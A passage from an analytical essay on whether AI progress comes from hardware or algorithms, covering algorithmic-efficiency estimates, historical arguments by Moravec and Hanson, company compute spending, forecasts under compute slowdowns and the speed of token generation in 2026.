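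This gives hardware a larger role than a simple split between hardware and software suggests, but the gains from hardware also depend on algorithms. Additional chips made the Transformer more valuable, and growth in compute would have achieved much less if developers had still been training LSTMs. If compute stopped growing, developers would keep all of the advantage they have already gained from the Transformer, though that advantage would stop growing.

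### Progress at a fixed size

The strongest scale-dependent claims rest on extrapolation, so it helps to see how much small models have improved when their size and data stay the same. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) analyzes the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a set loss as quickly as possible. All contestants use eight H100 chips and the same text dataset, and the organizers keep the code and timing of every record.

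Gundlach estimates that the compute needed has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 a year, or roughly 30 between 2019 and 2026. Gains were similar in a 350-million-parameter version of the contest and in a test at 1.5 billion parameters, though the smallest models gained slightly more than the larger ones. None of the contest's techniques seems to depend strongly on scale. This fits the MIT paper's claim that most improvements give the same gain at any scale and only a few give larger gains as scale increases.

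The rate also matches the 1.58 times a year that Gundlach derives from the paper for models of around 10¹⁸ FLOP, but this is partly a coincidence. The paper's figure covers 2012 to 2023 and includes gains from the switch to Transformers, while the contest's rate excludes them because every entry is already a Transformer. For 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover, the paper's experiments predict a gain of 2.85 times and the contest's rate implies 6.77 times. Gundlach suspects both that contestants have tuned their models to this one task and that his team's paper missed some innovations.

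The contest began only in 2024, with a new version of the GPT-2 design. Gundlach spreads the gain over seven years because the design dates from 2019, but contestants made the improvements in about two. They used a fixed set of chips, though they could borrow ideas that others had developed with far more compute.

Cunningham and colleagues write in a footnote that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They attribute the whole drop to algorithmic progress but cite no source. That would be a speedup of about 2.5 times a year, which would contradict the claim that small models have gained little from algorithms.

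A similar fall in cost is better documented, and it has several causes. In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, while the original had cost about $43,000 to train. The cost thus fell about 600-fold. The time fell only 56-fold, from 168 hours to 3, and on very different machines. Byrnes roughly divides the 600 into four factors:

| Cause | Factor |
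|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software better fitted to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

On this guess, learning algorithms improved by only about 26% a year, and all the software causes together produced gains of a little over 90% a year. The factors are very uncertain. Gundlach, using an earlier replication that cost $672 in 2024, credits hardware with a factor of about 10 in five years. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how much compute GPT-2 took, because reports of the number of passes through its training text range from 12 to 100. If the factor of 700 resembles this one, most of it came from causes other than better algorithms.

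Byrnes's critics think he and the MIT team overlook a great deal. One commenter listed 15 techniques the ablations did not cover, including a newer training rule that may be worth a factor of 2 by itself. A member of the MIT team replied that most of the important ones came after 2023, when their study ends. The same commenter pointed to Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021. It matched two model families from 2023 on a test of everyday reasoning with about a tenth of their compute, even though DeepMind had sized it by Kaplan's rule. Byrnes suspects that DeepMind had better data, including about 20 times as much text from books. Whatever the cause, something the ablations did not test seems to have reduced the compute needed by a factor of ten.

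### Whether researchers found what they were looking for

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past algorithms favored large scale, and describe an extreme case to show what that could mean. Let A stand for the quality of the algorithms and T for training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms help here only while A is smaller than T. If compute stops growing, capability rises until A equals T and then stays at T², however much the algorithms improve. If algorithms worked this way, hardware would cap software progress.

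But they also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because companies kept increasing compute. A company that expects ten times the compute next year has little reason to look for methods that help only small runs. If compute stayed fixed for a long time, researchers would have good reason to look for such methods, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Past progress would then be a poor guide to what software could achieve on a fixed supply of chips.

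The speedrun gives this idea some support. When the rules rewarded progress at one small size, contestants found a 30-fold improvement, and the contest's founder says that some of the techniques probably won't work on larger models. People had little reason to look for such techniques while they were trying to build the biggest model. Still, a 30-fold improvement is far smaller than the improvement of thousands of times that the Transformer is supposed to give at large scale. Further gains may also be harder to find, because the contestants started from a design that nobody had tuned for speed at that small size.

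## How hardware helps researchers find better algorithms

In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson asked on his blog, Overcoming Bias, why chips and algorithms seemed to improve at about the same pace. Huge companies develop chips through closely coordinated research, he wrote, while algorithms come from many small artisans who copy one another and mostly work on their own kind of problem. Computing had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, and the algorithms for which he had figures had improved at between half and twice that rate, so he suspected a common cause.

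Hanson thought the explanation that best fit what he had heard was that better hardware leads to better algorithms. Researchers always have plenty of decent ideas but lack the computing power to explore most of them. Each generation of machines lets them try more, and some of those ideas beat the old methods. He later added that people may already know of better algorithms that need too much computing for small machines, and switch to them as machines become more powerful. The Transformer may be an example, since its advantage seems to increase with scale.

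Two other explanations don't require hardware to cause algorithmic progress. The same money could pay for both kinds of progress, since a growing industry hires both chip designers and programmers. Or the match could be a coincidence, due partly to the choice of examples. Hanson's figures came from solvers, games and physics simulations. When Sherry and Thompson worked through textbooks, they found that the typical algorithm had improved much more slowly than chips. Software for language models, on the other hand, has improved faster than chips. There may be less of a match to explain than Hanson thought. Hardware could still drive algorithmic progress, because a cause and its effect needn't grow at the same rate.

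Hanson's explanation predicts that parallel algorithms would keep improving while step-by-step ones slowed down, because clock rates had stalled but chips kept gaining in parallel work. That has held up fairly well. Methods for linear programs stalled at about the same time as clock rates, and neural networks, which suit parallel chips, advanced rapidly. He also predicted that parallel algorithms would slow down once parallel hardware did. Nobody can test that yet, because AI companies still increase their compute severalfold a year.

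### Thirty years at one MIPS

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI improves as fast as its researchers get better machines, and that for thirty years they got none. Computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the ones AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS, or one million instructions per second. The price of such a machine fell from a few million dollars in the 1960s to $1,000 in 1990, but laboratories used the savings to buy more computers instead of better ones. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print, recognize speech and drive cars across the country.

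Many of Moravec's colleagues disagreed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were good enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. McCarthy was wrong, at least about neural networks. Hernandez and Brown calculate that AlexNet took almost 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. A 1 MIPS computer would have needed more than 8,000 years to do that. Even EfficientNet, which reached the same accuracy with 44 times less compute, would have taken almost two centuries to train on that computer.

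That calculation shows that slow machines ruled out one successful method, but not that faster machines would have brought steady progress. Hanson (1998) pressed Moravec on this point in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asking why, if the power of a typical researcher's computer determines the pace of progress, we shouldn't fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers.

Moravec answered with a small model in which human-level AI needs a 100-million-MIPS computer and 1,000 researchers will have workstations that powerful in year 20. If their funders keep only ten researchers and give each a supercomputer, they will have enough power by year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could do the necessary trial and error in time, because many contributions depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He conceded that researchers matter too, but still thought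 that computing power was the main constraint under the conditions of the time.

Hanson also objected to the examples of chess, vision, speech and handwriting. Many researchers had avoided these fields because they knew the work needed a lot of computing. Those researchers had picked problems they thought were limited by a program's knowledge, and faster machines might not help with those.

Changes in funding also make it harder to isolate the effect of hardware. Funding for AI shrank around 1970, which affected staffing as well as equipment. The two are a little easier to separate in the early 1980s, when funding recovered and the number of research groups grew, but their machines stayed at 1 MIPS. If hardware held AI back, the additional researchers should have achieved little. Moravec thought that they did achieve little, but he gave no independent measure of progress.

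### How Moravec's forecast has fared

Moravec estimated that a vision program needs about 1,000 MIPS to match the human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS. He expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030.

By one measure, home computers have already reached Moravec's target of 100 million MIPS. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, can perform about 10¹⁴ operations per second on 32-bit numbers, which is 100 million MIPS if each operation counts as one instruction. After inflation, its price is close to the $1,000 in 1998 dollars that Moravec had in mind, though he meant a whole computer. An ordinary processor, which runs a much wider range of programs well, still falls short by a factor of several hundred. The target is also uncertain.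 Anders Sandberg estimated 10 billion MIPS from the connections between groups of brain cells. Home computers would need another 12 to 15 years to reach that figure if price-performance keeps improving at its recent rate.

Moravec was less accurate about how people would use the hardware. He thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person, so AI would have to wait for cheap machines, but companies have spent billions on AI. He rightly expected developers to train programs on big central computers and copy the results to smaller ones, but he guessed that the big computers would be perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the small ones. Colossus has about two million times the power of the machine he thought would match a human brain. He was right about the hardware trend but not about which algorithms would use it. He thought more specialized designs would work much better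 than neural networks for robots.

### Ideas that waited for the right chip

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes a more general version of Moravec's argument in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). He looks back over seventy years of AI and finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers first built human experts' knowledge into their programs, which helped for a while. Then search and learning, two general methods that improve with more computation, overtook the hand-built programs. Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computing, so on his account cheaper hardware mainly changes which methods work best.

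Sutton chose his cases with hindsight, though, and researchers still had to invent the general methods he favors. The Transformer relies heavily on learning, as he recommends, but nobody published it until 2017.

Neural networks are the best example of an idea that became practical only with better hardware. By the 1980s researchers had *backpropagation*, the standard method for calculating how to change each parameter during training, and by 1989 they had combined it with a network design suited to images. Most of the field took little interest in deep networks until 2012. Large networks were impractically slow to train until researchers turned to GPUs. In 2012, AlexNet's developers trained it in about six days on two GPUs made for video games. That same year a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats, and a year later another team did similar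 work with a small number of GPUs.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this a *hardware lottery*, in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. One possible loser is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to track how an object's parts fit together. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors, but very slowly on chips that specialize in multiplying large grids of numbers. Nobody knows whether they would have succeeded on more suitable chips, so it is hard to say how much progress has been lost this way.

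The 2012 breakthrough in neural networks is more consistent with hardware limiting AI progress than with hardware setting its pace. Chip makers kept doubling transistor counts through the years when neural networks attracted little interest. The networks became practical when researchers could use graphics processors, which had been developed for video games. Deep networks also needed data, and ImageNet's labeled pictures had been available only since 2009. A forecaster therefore could not have predicted the date of the breakthrough from Moore's law.

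### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that faster machines would not bring the understanding that AI needs. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks their argument into steps. Human-level AI requires software as well as hardware, and people could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. To understand the brain well enough by 2045, scientists would have to make progress far faster than they do now.

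Allen and Greaves expected the opposite because of what they called the *complexity brake*. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, and that understanding its structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

The brake that Allen and Greaves described may well hold for brain science, but AI developers mostly avoided it. They built language models from scratch, with little knowledge of the brain, and they still don't fully understand how those models work. Computing power could replace understanding more than Allen and Greaves expected.

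Their argument could still apply to the search for algorithms. Economists often find that new ideas become harder to discover as a field advances, so keeping up the same rate of progress takes more and more people or equipment. If that is true of AI, growing compute may have helped keep algorithms improving.

### A formula for research output

In 1998 Hanson told Moravec that they needed a *production function*, a formula that gives the rate of discovery for any number of researchers and any amount of computing power. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, proposed one:

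Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is research output, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers, and A covers everything else that affects productivity. The exponents mean that 1% more compute raises output by about 0.2%, while 1% more researchers raise it by about 0.8%. If K doubles every two years while L and A stay fixed, output grows by a factor of 2^0.2, about 1.15, every two years and doubles every ten years. The yearly numbers of AI papers and patents have in fact doubled about every ten years.

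Douglas and Verstyuk based the 0.2 on data from American companies that do scientific research and development, rather than choosing it to fit those numbers. In 2017, these companies paid their employees about 80% of the value they added. In competitive markets, and if the formula has the right shape, each input's share of income equals its exponent, so labor's exponent is about 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for capital.

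The 0.2 therefore covers buildings, laboratory equipment and profit as well as computers, and Douglas and Verstyuk say it could be an upper bound. But AI companies spend much more on computers than an ordinary research company does. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites an estimate for OpenAI that implies an exponent of about 0.33 for compute. At 0.33, output would double every six years instead of every ten.

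The assumption of fixed labor is less realistic. The number of computer scientists and systems analysts, which Douglas and Verstyuk use for L, has grown faster than the American workforce. If it grew 3% a year, the formula would predict a doubling every seven and a half years. When they use the actual numbers of researchers, the formula's predictions are mostly too low for papers and patents in the earlier decades and too high in the latest one. This could be because ideas have become harder to find.

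The formula also assumes that AI gets a constant share of the country's computing power, which was clearly false by the 2010s. Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. An index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from thousands of AI benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than the formula predicts.

More realistic figures for AI's computing power largely fix this. Training compute doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2022. If K did the same, output would double every two and a half years, close to the benchmark index. But most of that growth came from higher spending, so better chips explain less of the progress after this correction. Douglas and Verstyuk still conclude that Moore's law has been the main driver of AI progress. That is plausible for the decades before 2010, but their data can't really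 prove it. Compute, researchers and output all rose fairly steadily, and many formulas would fit such smooth trends about equally well.

### What AI companies spend on experiments

Company accounts give more direct evidence of how much compute researchers use. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how three AI developers divided their research and development budgets for compute:

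| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Final training runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 77.4% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 87.7% |

Besides experiments with new algorithms, "everything else" includes tests at different scales, the production of synthetic training data, and models that the companies never released. The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers debug or wait between runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

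Even so, OpenAI spent about nine dollars on exploration and other development for every dollar it spent on finished models, so it must have expected to learn a great deal that way. GPT-5 apparently took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but developing it probably took more compute in total. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

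If catching up is easier than leading, followers should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's larger share for final runs is consistent with this, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to draw a conclusion.

### Whether researchers can make up for missing compute

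High spending on compute shows that it is useful, but companies might have managed with less compute and more people. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily compute and people can replace each other. They used 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how strongly companies change their mix of compute and staff when relative prices change. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, so more researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of compute eventually holds research back no matter how many people work on it.

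Whitfill and Wu first treated all research compute as equally useful, and got an elasticity of 2.58. If wages rose 10% relative to the price of compute, companies would use about 28% more compute per employee. Then they assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, and counted how many of these a company could afford:

number of large experiments = *x* × research compute ÷ training compute

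Here *x* accounts for what researchers can learn from smaller runs. If they can rely on tests a thousandth the size of the largest model, *x* is 1,000. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the paper's model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that staff can't replace large experiments at all.

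The two results differ because compute got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. A FLOP cost less each year, and companies bought many more of them per employee, which looks like substituting compute for labor. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment close to their size cost more each year. Companies kept paying for such experiments, which suggests they had no good alternative.

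Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training. Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is about nine times that amount. A constant error would matter little, but the fixed ratio means that the number of large experiments never changes in the data, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate falls to 0.89, just across the dividing line, when they calculate compute prices differently.

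How much hardware helps researchers find a better algorithm seems to depend on the algorithm. Peter Barnett, in "Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models" (2025), listed 36 innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each took to develop. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips. But the compute used to develop the more compute-intensive innovations doubled every year.

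The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, the two changes with the largest scale-dependent gains, illustrate this range. Google's researchers trained the largest model in their 2017 Transformer paper on eight chips in three and a half days. DeepMind trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, to establish the Chinchilla rule. A small laboratory could have tested the Transformer but not the Chinchilla rule. Barnett's list also leaves out failed ideas, which used compute too, and counting innovations gives a minor adjustment as much weight as the Transformer.

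### DeepSeek and the export controls

A shortage of hardware can also give researchers a reason to look for efficient algorithms. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia then made the H800 for Chinese customers. Denain and Wu note that it has the same peak speed as the H100 but moves data more slowly.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips, and its engineers focused much of their effort on the chips' weak point. They scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while data moved between them, wrote their own code for those transfers, and did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. They also used a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. The final run took 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. That widely quoted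 figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

This is some of the best evidence that research can adapt to scarce hardware, as Cunningham and colleagues suggested it might, but it doesn't show that research can do without hardware. DeepSeek still had thousands of chips and could build on ideas that others had found using more. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the chip restrictions were a bigger problem than money. Nobody knows how much faster the company would have progressed with better chips.

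### What would happen if compute grew more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tried to calculate how much AI progress would slow down if compute growth slowed. They measured progress by the *time horizon*, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A system with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

They start with two equations:

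time horizon = F(*A* × *C*)

yearly growth rate of *A* ∝ *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

*A* is the efficiency of the algorithms, *C* is training compute and *E* is experimental compute. In the first equation, the time horizon depends on effective compute. In the second, λ measures how much additional experimental compute helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *A* can keep growing at a steady rate only if *E*^λ grows as fast as *A*^β. On a log scale, *A* then grows λ/β times as fast as *E*.

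If training and experimental compute grow together, the two equations combine into one:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the direct benefit of additional training compute. With the values that Whitfill and colleagues use, 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the time horizon by about 7.7. Larger training runs contribute a factor of 2.8, and better algorithms found through additional experiments contribute a factor of 2.7. By this estimate, almost half of the benefit of more compute comes from research.

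The formula also implies that if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the slowdown would delay the same milestone by seven years.

However, they assumed that better algorithms depend on compute. Their second equation has no term for researchers, so algorithms can improve only through experiments. In an appendix, they add researchers, with OpenAI's staff growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. Halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. That version still rules out researchers easily replacing compute, a possibility that Whitfill and Wu's first estimate would allow.

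The experimental test covers only the direct effect. It compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay the same. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, though the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. If that leveling off is real, a slowdown would delay a one-week time horizon by seven years instead of two.

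Newer data cast some doubt on the strict proportion. Whitfill and colleagues relied on a time horizon that had doubled every seven months since 2019. In "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and a later correction of up to 20% in recent values doesn't restore the seven-month pace. If the proportion were exact, compute growth would have had to speed up by a similar factor. But OpenAI's spending on research compute less than doubled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's projection, so something else probably contributed, such as the move to reasoning models.

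### How algorithms change hardware

Algorithms also influence hardware, which complicates all these estimates. Moravec described an early case from the 1980s, when chip and computer designers replaced their drafting boards with workstations and programs took over more of the design work. The time needed to bring out a new generation of computers fell from two years to less than nine months.

Chip designers now also tailor chips to particular algorithms. Nvidia first added circuits for multiplying grids of numbers to a data center chip in 2017, five years after AlexNet showed what neural networks could do. A new chip takes two to three years to develop and has to stay useful for several more, so designers prefer algorithms that already have many users. This tailoring makes those algorithms cheaper to run, which gives researchers another reason to keep using them. AI computing has therefore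 become cheaper partly because chips were designed for earlier algorithms.

Better algorithms also bring in money for more chips, because good models attract spending. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that capital spending on AI across the industry was approaching $1 trillion a year. Compute and algorithms would therefore have risen together even if experiments had done little to help researchers find better methods.

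## From chip speed to the speed of thought

The argument that machines will outthink people often starts by comparing transistors with neurons. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while a neuron rarely fires more than a few hundred times. The ratio is around ten million, the same advantage Kurzweil claimed for electronic circuits over the brain.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more cautious version of the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They assume it might take 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike. If a transistor performs a billion operations a second and a neuron spikes a hundred times a second, a machine could still run human-quality thought 10,000 times faster than a brain.

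Readers disagreed about what "1,000 transistor operations" means. If it means the total number of switches, it is far too low, since a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers contains about 20,000 transistors. Defenders of the passage take it to mean 1,000 sequential steps, with any number of transistors working in parallel at each step. That looks like more than enough, because a multiplication takes only about eight clock cycles and a chip can combine a neuron's many inputs in parallel.

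The argument is reasonable as its defenders read it, but it then applies only to a machine with enough circuits to work on every part of a brain's computation at once, which nobody has built. The ratio also isn't evidence about trends. Clock rates stalled around 2004, and Nvidia's AI chips run at lower clock rates than the desktop processors of that year, so transistors already had the same speed advantage over neurons when no program could hold a conversation.

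### How long one token takes

A language model is a stack of layers, often around a hundred. The numbers that represent the latest token enter the first layer, which multiplies them by grids of parameters and passes the result to the next layer. No layer can start until the one before it has finished. When writing an answer, the model also can't start on another token until the last layer has produced the current one. The model reads a question much faster than it writes an answer because it already has all the question's tokens and can process them together.

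Ege Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, estimated how long these steps take on Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Its clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second, but fetching a number takes about 30 ticks from the nearest memory on the chip and 200 to 350 from the next nearest. Because of this wait and the delay in starting each operation, even multiplying two tiny grids of numbers takes about 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 ticks. A multiplication big enough to keep most of the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds.

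Erdil assumed 100 layers, with two multiplications in each that have to run one after the other:

100 microseconds × 200 = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second

At 50 tokens per second, each token takes 20 milliseconds, or 28 million clock cycles. A neuron that fires a hundred times a second fires twice in that time.

Erdil's estimate of 50 tokens per second applies to the chips and models of its time and depends on two assumptions. First, he counted 200 multiplications because some designs run two parts of each layer at the same time. Otherwise there would be about 400, and the model would produce 25 tokens per second. Second, he assumed that the operator wants to keep the chip busy. If the operator let most of it sit idle, 200 multiplications at 4.5 microseconds each would take under a millisecond, allowing over 1,000 tokens per second. The estimate is therefore closer to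 an economic limit than a physical one.

His calculation leaves out two other delays, which matter most when a machine serves few users. The chip has to read every parameter it uses from memory for each new token, and if several chips share the work, they have to exchange results after each part of a layer. Take a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit number, which makes 140 gigabytes. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second. If each exchange between chips takes 10 microseconds and the start-up delay is the same as on the A100, one token for one user takes roughly this long:

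| Step | 8 chips | 64 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the parameters | 5.2 ms | 0.65 ms |
| 200 exchanges between chips | 2.0 ms | 2.0 ms |
| Starting 200 multiplications | 0.9 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Arithmetic | 0.02 ms | 0.002 ms |
| Total | 8.1 ms | 3.6 ms |
| Tokens per second | 123 | 281 |

On eight chips, the arithmetic takes up about a four-hundredth of the total time for an answer, so chips with twice the FLOP per second and the same memory would hardly speed it up. Using more chips helps because each one has fewer parameters to read. But eight times as many chips would make the answer only 2.3 times as fast if the other delays stayed the same, and those delays would probably grow, because exchanges among 64 chips take longer than among eight.

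### Speeds in 2026

Companies now sell several speeds, sometimes for the same model. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, at up to 750 tokens per second. OpenAI says this is up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. Benj Edwards reported in *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a standard speed of 68.2 tokens per second.

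Paid fast modes fall between these extremes. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times the usual output speed from the same model, with no change in its abilities. *The Sol Also Rises* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's plans, gives approximate speeds for two other fast modes. The highest speed comes from a smaller model that OpenAI released for programming in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) gives its speed as over 1,000 tokens per second.

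| Service | Tokens per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | calculated from OpenAI's figures |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 68 | Edwards |
| OpenAI's Codex, fast | about 100 | *The Sol Also Rises* |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast | about 150 | *The Sol Also Rises* |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast | up to 170 | calculated from Edwards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | OpenAI |
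| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller model | over 1,000 | OpenAI |

The standard services are about as fast as Erdil's estimate from early 2024, although the world's stock of AI computing power has grown more than threefold a year. Companies used the additional power for more users, better models and longer answers. This comparison is between different models, so it doesn't rule out a gain in speed from chips. A model as good as those of early 2024 would probably run much faster today. But the best model available in August 2026 was no faster at the standard speed than the models Erdil described, although it was better.

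Ultrafast and Codex-Spark both run on chips from Cerebras, which makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer, about the size of a dinner plate. Each wafer holds 44 gigabytes of memory right beside its arithmetic units. Cerebras says this memory runs at 21,000 terabytes per second, about 6,000 times as fast as an H100's. That speed nearly removes the largest delay in the 70-billion-parameter example, though the model would need four wafers.

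Software can also make models faster. In *speculative decoding*, a small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, as it does when reading a question. Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues at Google reported in 2023 that this made a model two to three times as fast without changing its answers. While preparing Codex-Spark, OpenAI also reduced delays outside the model. It cut the overhead of each exchange between the user's computer and OpenAI's servers by 80% and halved the wait for the first token.

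### What speed costs

Most of the cost of speed comes from sharing a chip among fewer people. Once a chip has read a parameter from memory, it can apply that parameter for a hundred users almost as easily as for one. Suppose the eight H100s in the example rent for $20 an hour. Serving one user at 123 tokens per second, they would produce a million tokens for about $45. With 100 users at nearly the same speed, the cost would fall to about 45 cents. In practice each user would get slower responses, because the chips must also read the cached data for every conversation. An operator can therefore choose how much speed to give up for cheaper tokens.

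Prices reflect this choice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that Anthropic launched fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 at $150 per million output tokens, instead of the usual $25, for questions of ordinary length. Customers paid six times as much for answers that came 2.5 times as fast. The price has since come down, and fast mode now costs $50 for Opus 4.8, $40 for Opus 5.5 and $80 for the larger Fable 5.2. Anthropic recommends the standard speed for long tasks that the model does alone.

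OpenAI likewise says that ordinary GPUs still produce the cheapest tokens for most uses. Its two Cerebras services also show that high speed is harder to provide with larger models. Codex-Spark reached 1,000 tokens per second in February only because OpenAI made it smaller than the main model. Six months later, the full-sized GPT-5.6 Sol ran at three-quarters of that speed, but OpenAI had so little capacity that it offered the service only to selected customers.

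### How fast hardware could become

The replies to Erdil's post mostly accept his account of existing chips and argue about future ones. An engineer who works on AI accelerators pointed out that a GPU reuses the same arithmetic circuits for different parameters, while the brain has separate hardware for each connection. A company could copy the brain's approach by giving each parameter its own multiplying circuit. The engineer thought such a machine could run one to two million times as fast as a brain.

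The engineer calculated that an H100 contains about 560,000 multiplying circuits, so such a machine for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, would need the silicon of 310,000 H100s. The real number is probably twice that, because the calculation starts from an advertised speed that assumes the chip can skip half of the multiplications. Even 310,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost over $9 billion, to run one copy of a model from 2020. The engineer agreed that nobody would build this, since slower machines that share their circuits earn far more from the same silicon.

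Erdil replied that the speed of light would limit such a machine as well. A brain-sized network with 10¹⁵ circuits would cover about two square kilometers. A signal takes over three microseconds to travel one kilometer, so the whole machine could complete at most about 300,000 steps per second. That is 300 times the rate the engineer had assumed for the brain, far short of a million.

The engineer answered that the machine's parts needn't all work in step. Designers could divide it into thousands of chips, keep each layer's circuits close together and connect neighboring layers with optical fiber, so that no signal would have to cross the whole machine every clock cycle. This is a good answer to the limit on clock speed, but Erdil pointed out that the signals' travel time still adds to the wait for each token.

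Another commenter observed that multiplying two grids of numbers takes very few sequential steps if there are enough circuits. Each number in the result is a sum of products. For a sum of 4,096 products, a chip can do all the multiplications at once and then add the products in pairs, which takes 12 rounds. With 200 such operations and eight clock cycles for each round of multiplying or adding, a token would take about 21,000 cycles. At a billion cycles per second, that is 21 microseconds per token, or nearly 48,000 tokens per second, almost a thousand times Erdil's estimate. The calculation ignores the time spent moving data, which takes up most of the time on real chips, so it gives an upper limit on speed for that clock rate and design.

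In another reply, a commenter roughly estimated that a desktop processor gives off about 100,000 times as much power per cubic centimeter as the brain. Because chips can usually turn more power into a faster clock, the commenter expected that anyone who worked out how to run the brain's computations on silicon could run them much faster than the brain does. However, some of that heat only reflects silicon's lower efficiency. Erdil estimates that an H100 performs about as many operations per second as a brain but uses 700 watts instead of 20.

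Based on these arguments, a machine that thinks hundreds of times faster than today's models seems physically possible. Whether anyone builds one depends on how much buyers will pay for speed, since the same chips could serve many more buyers at slower speeds.

### Comparing tokens with human thought

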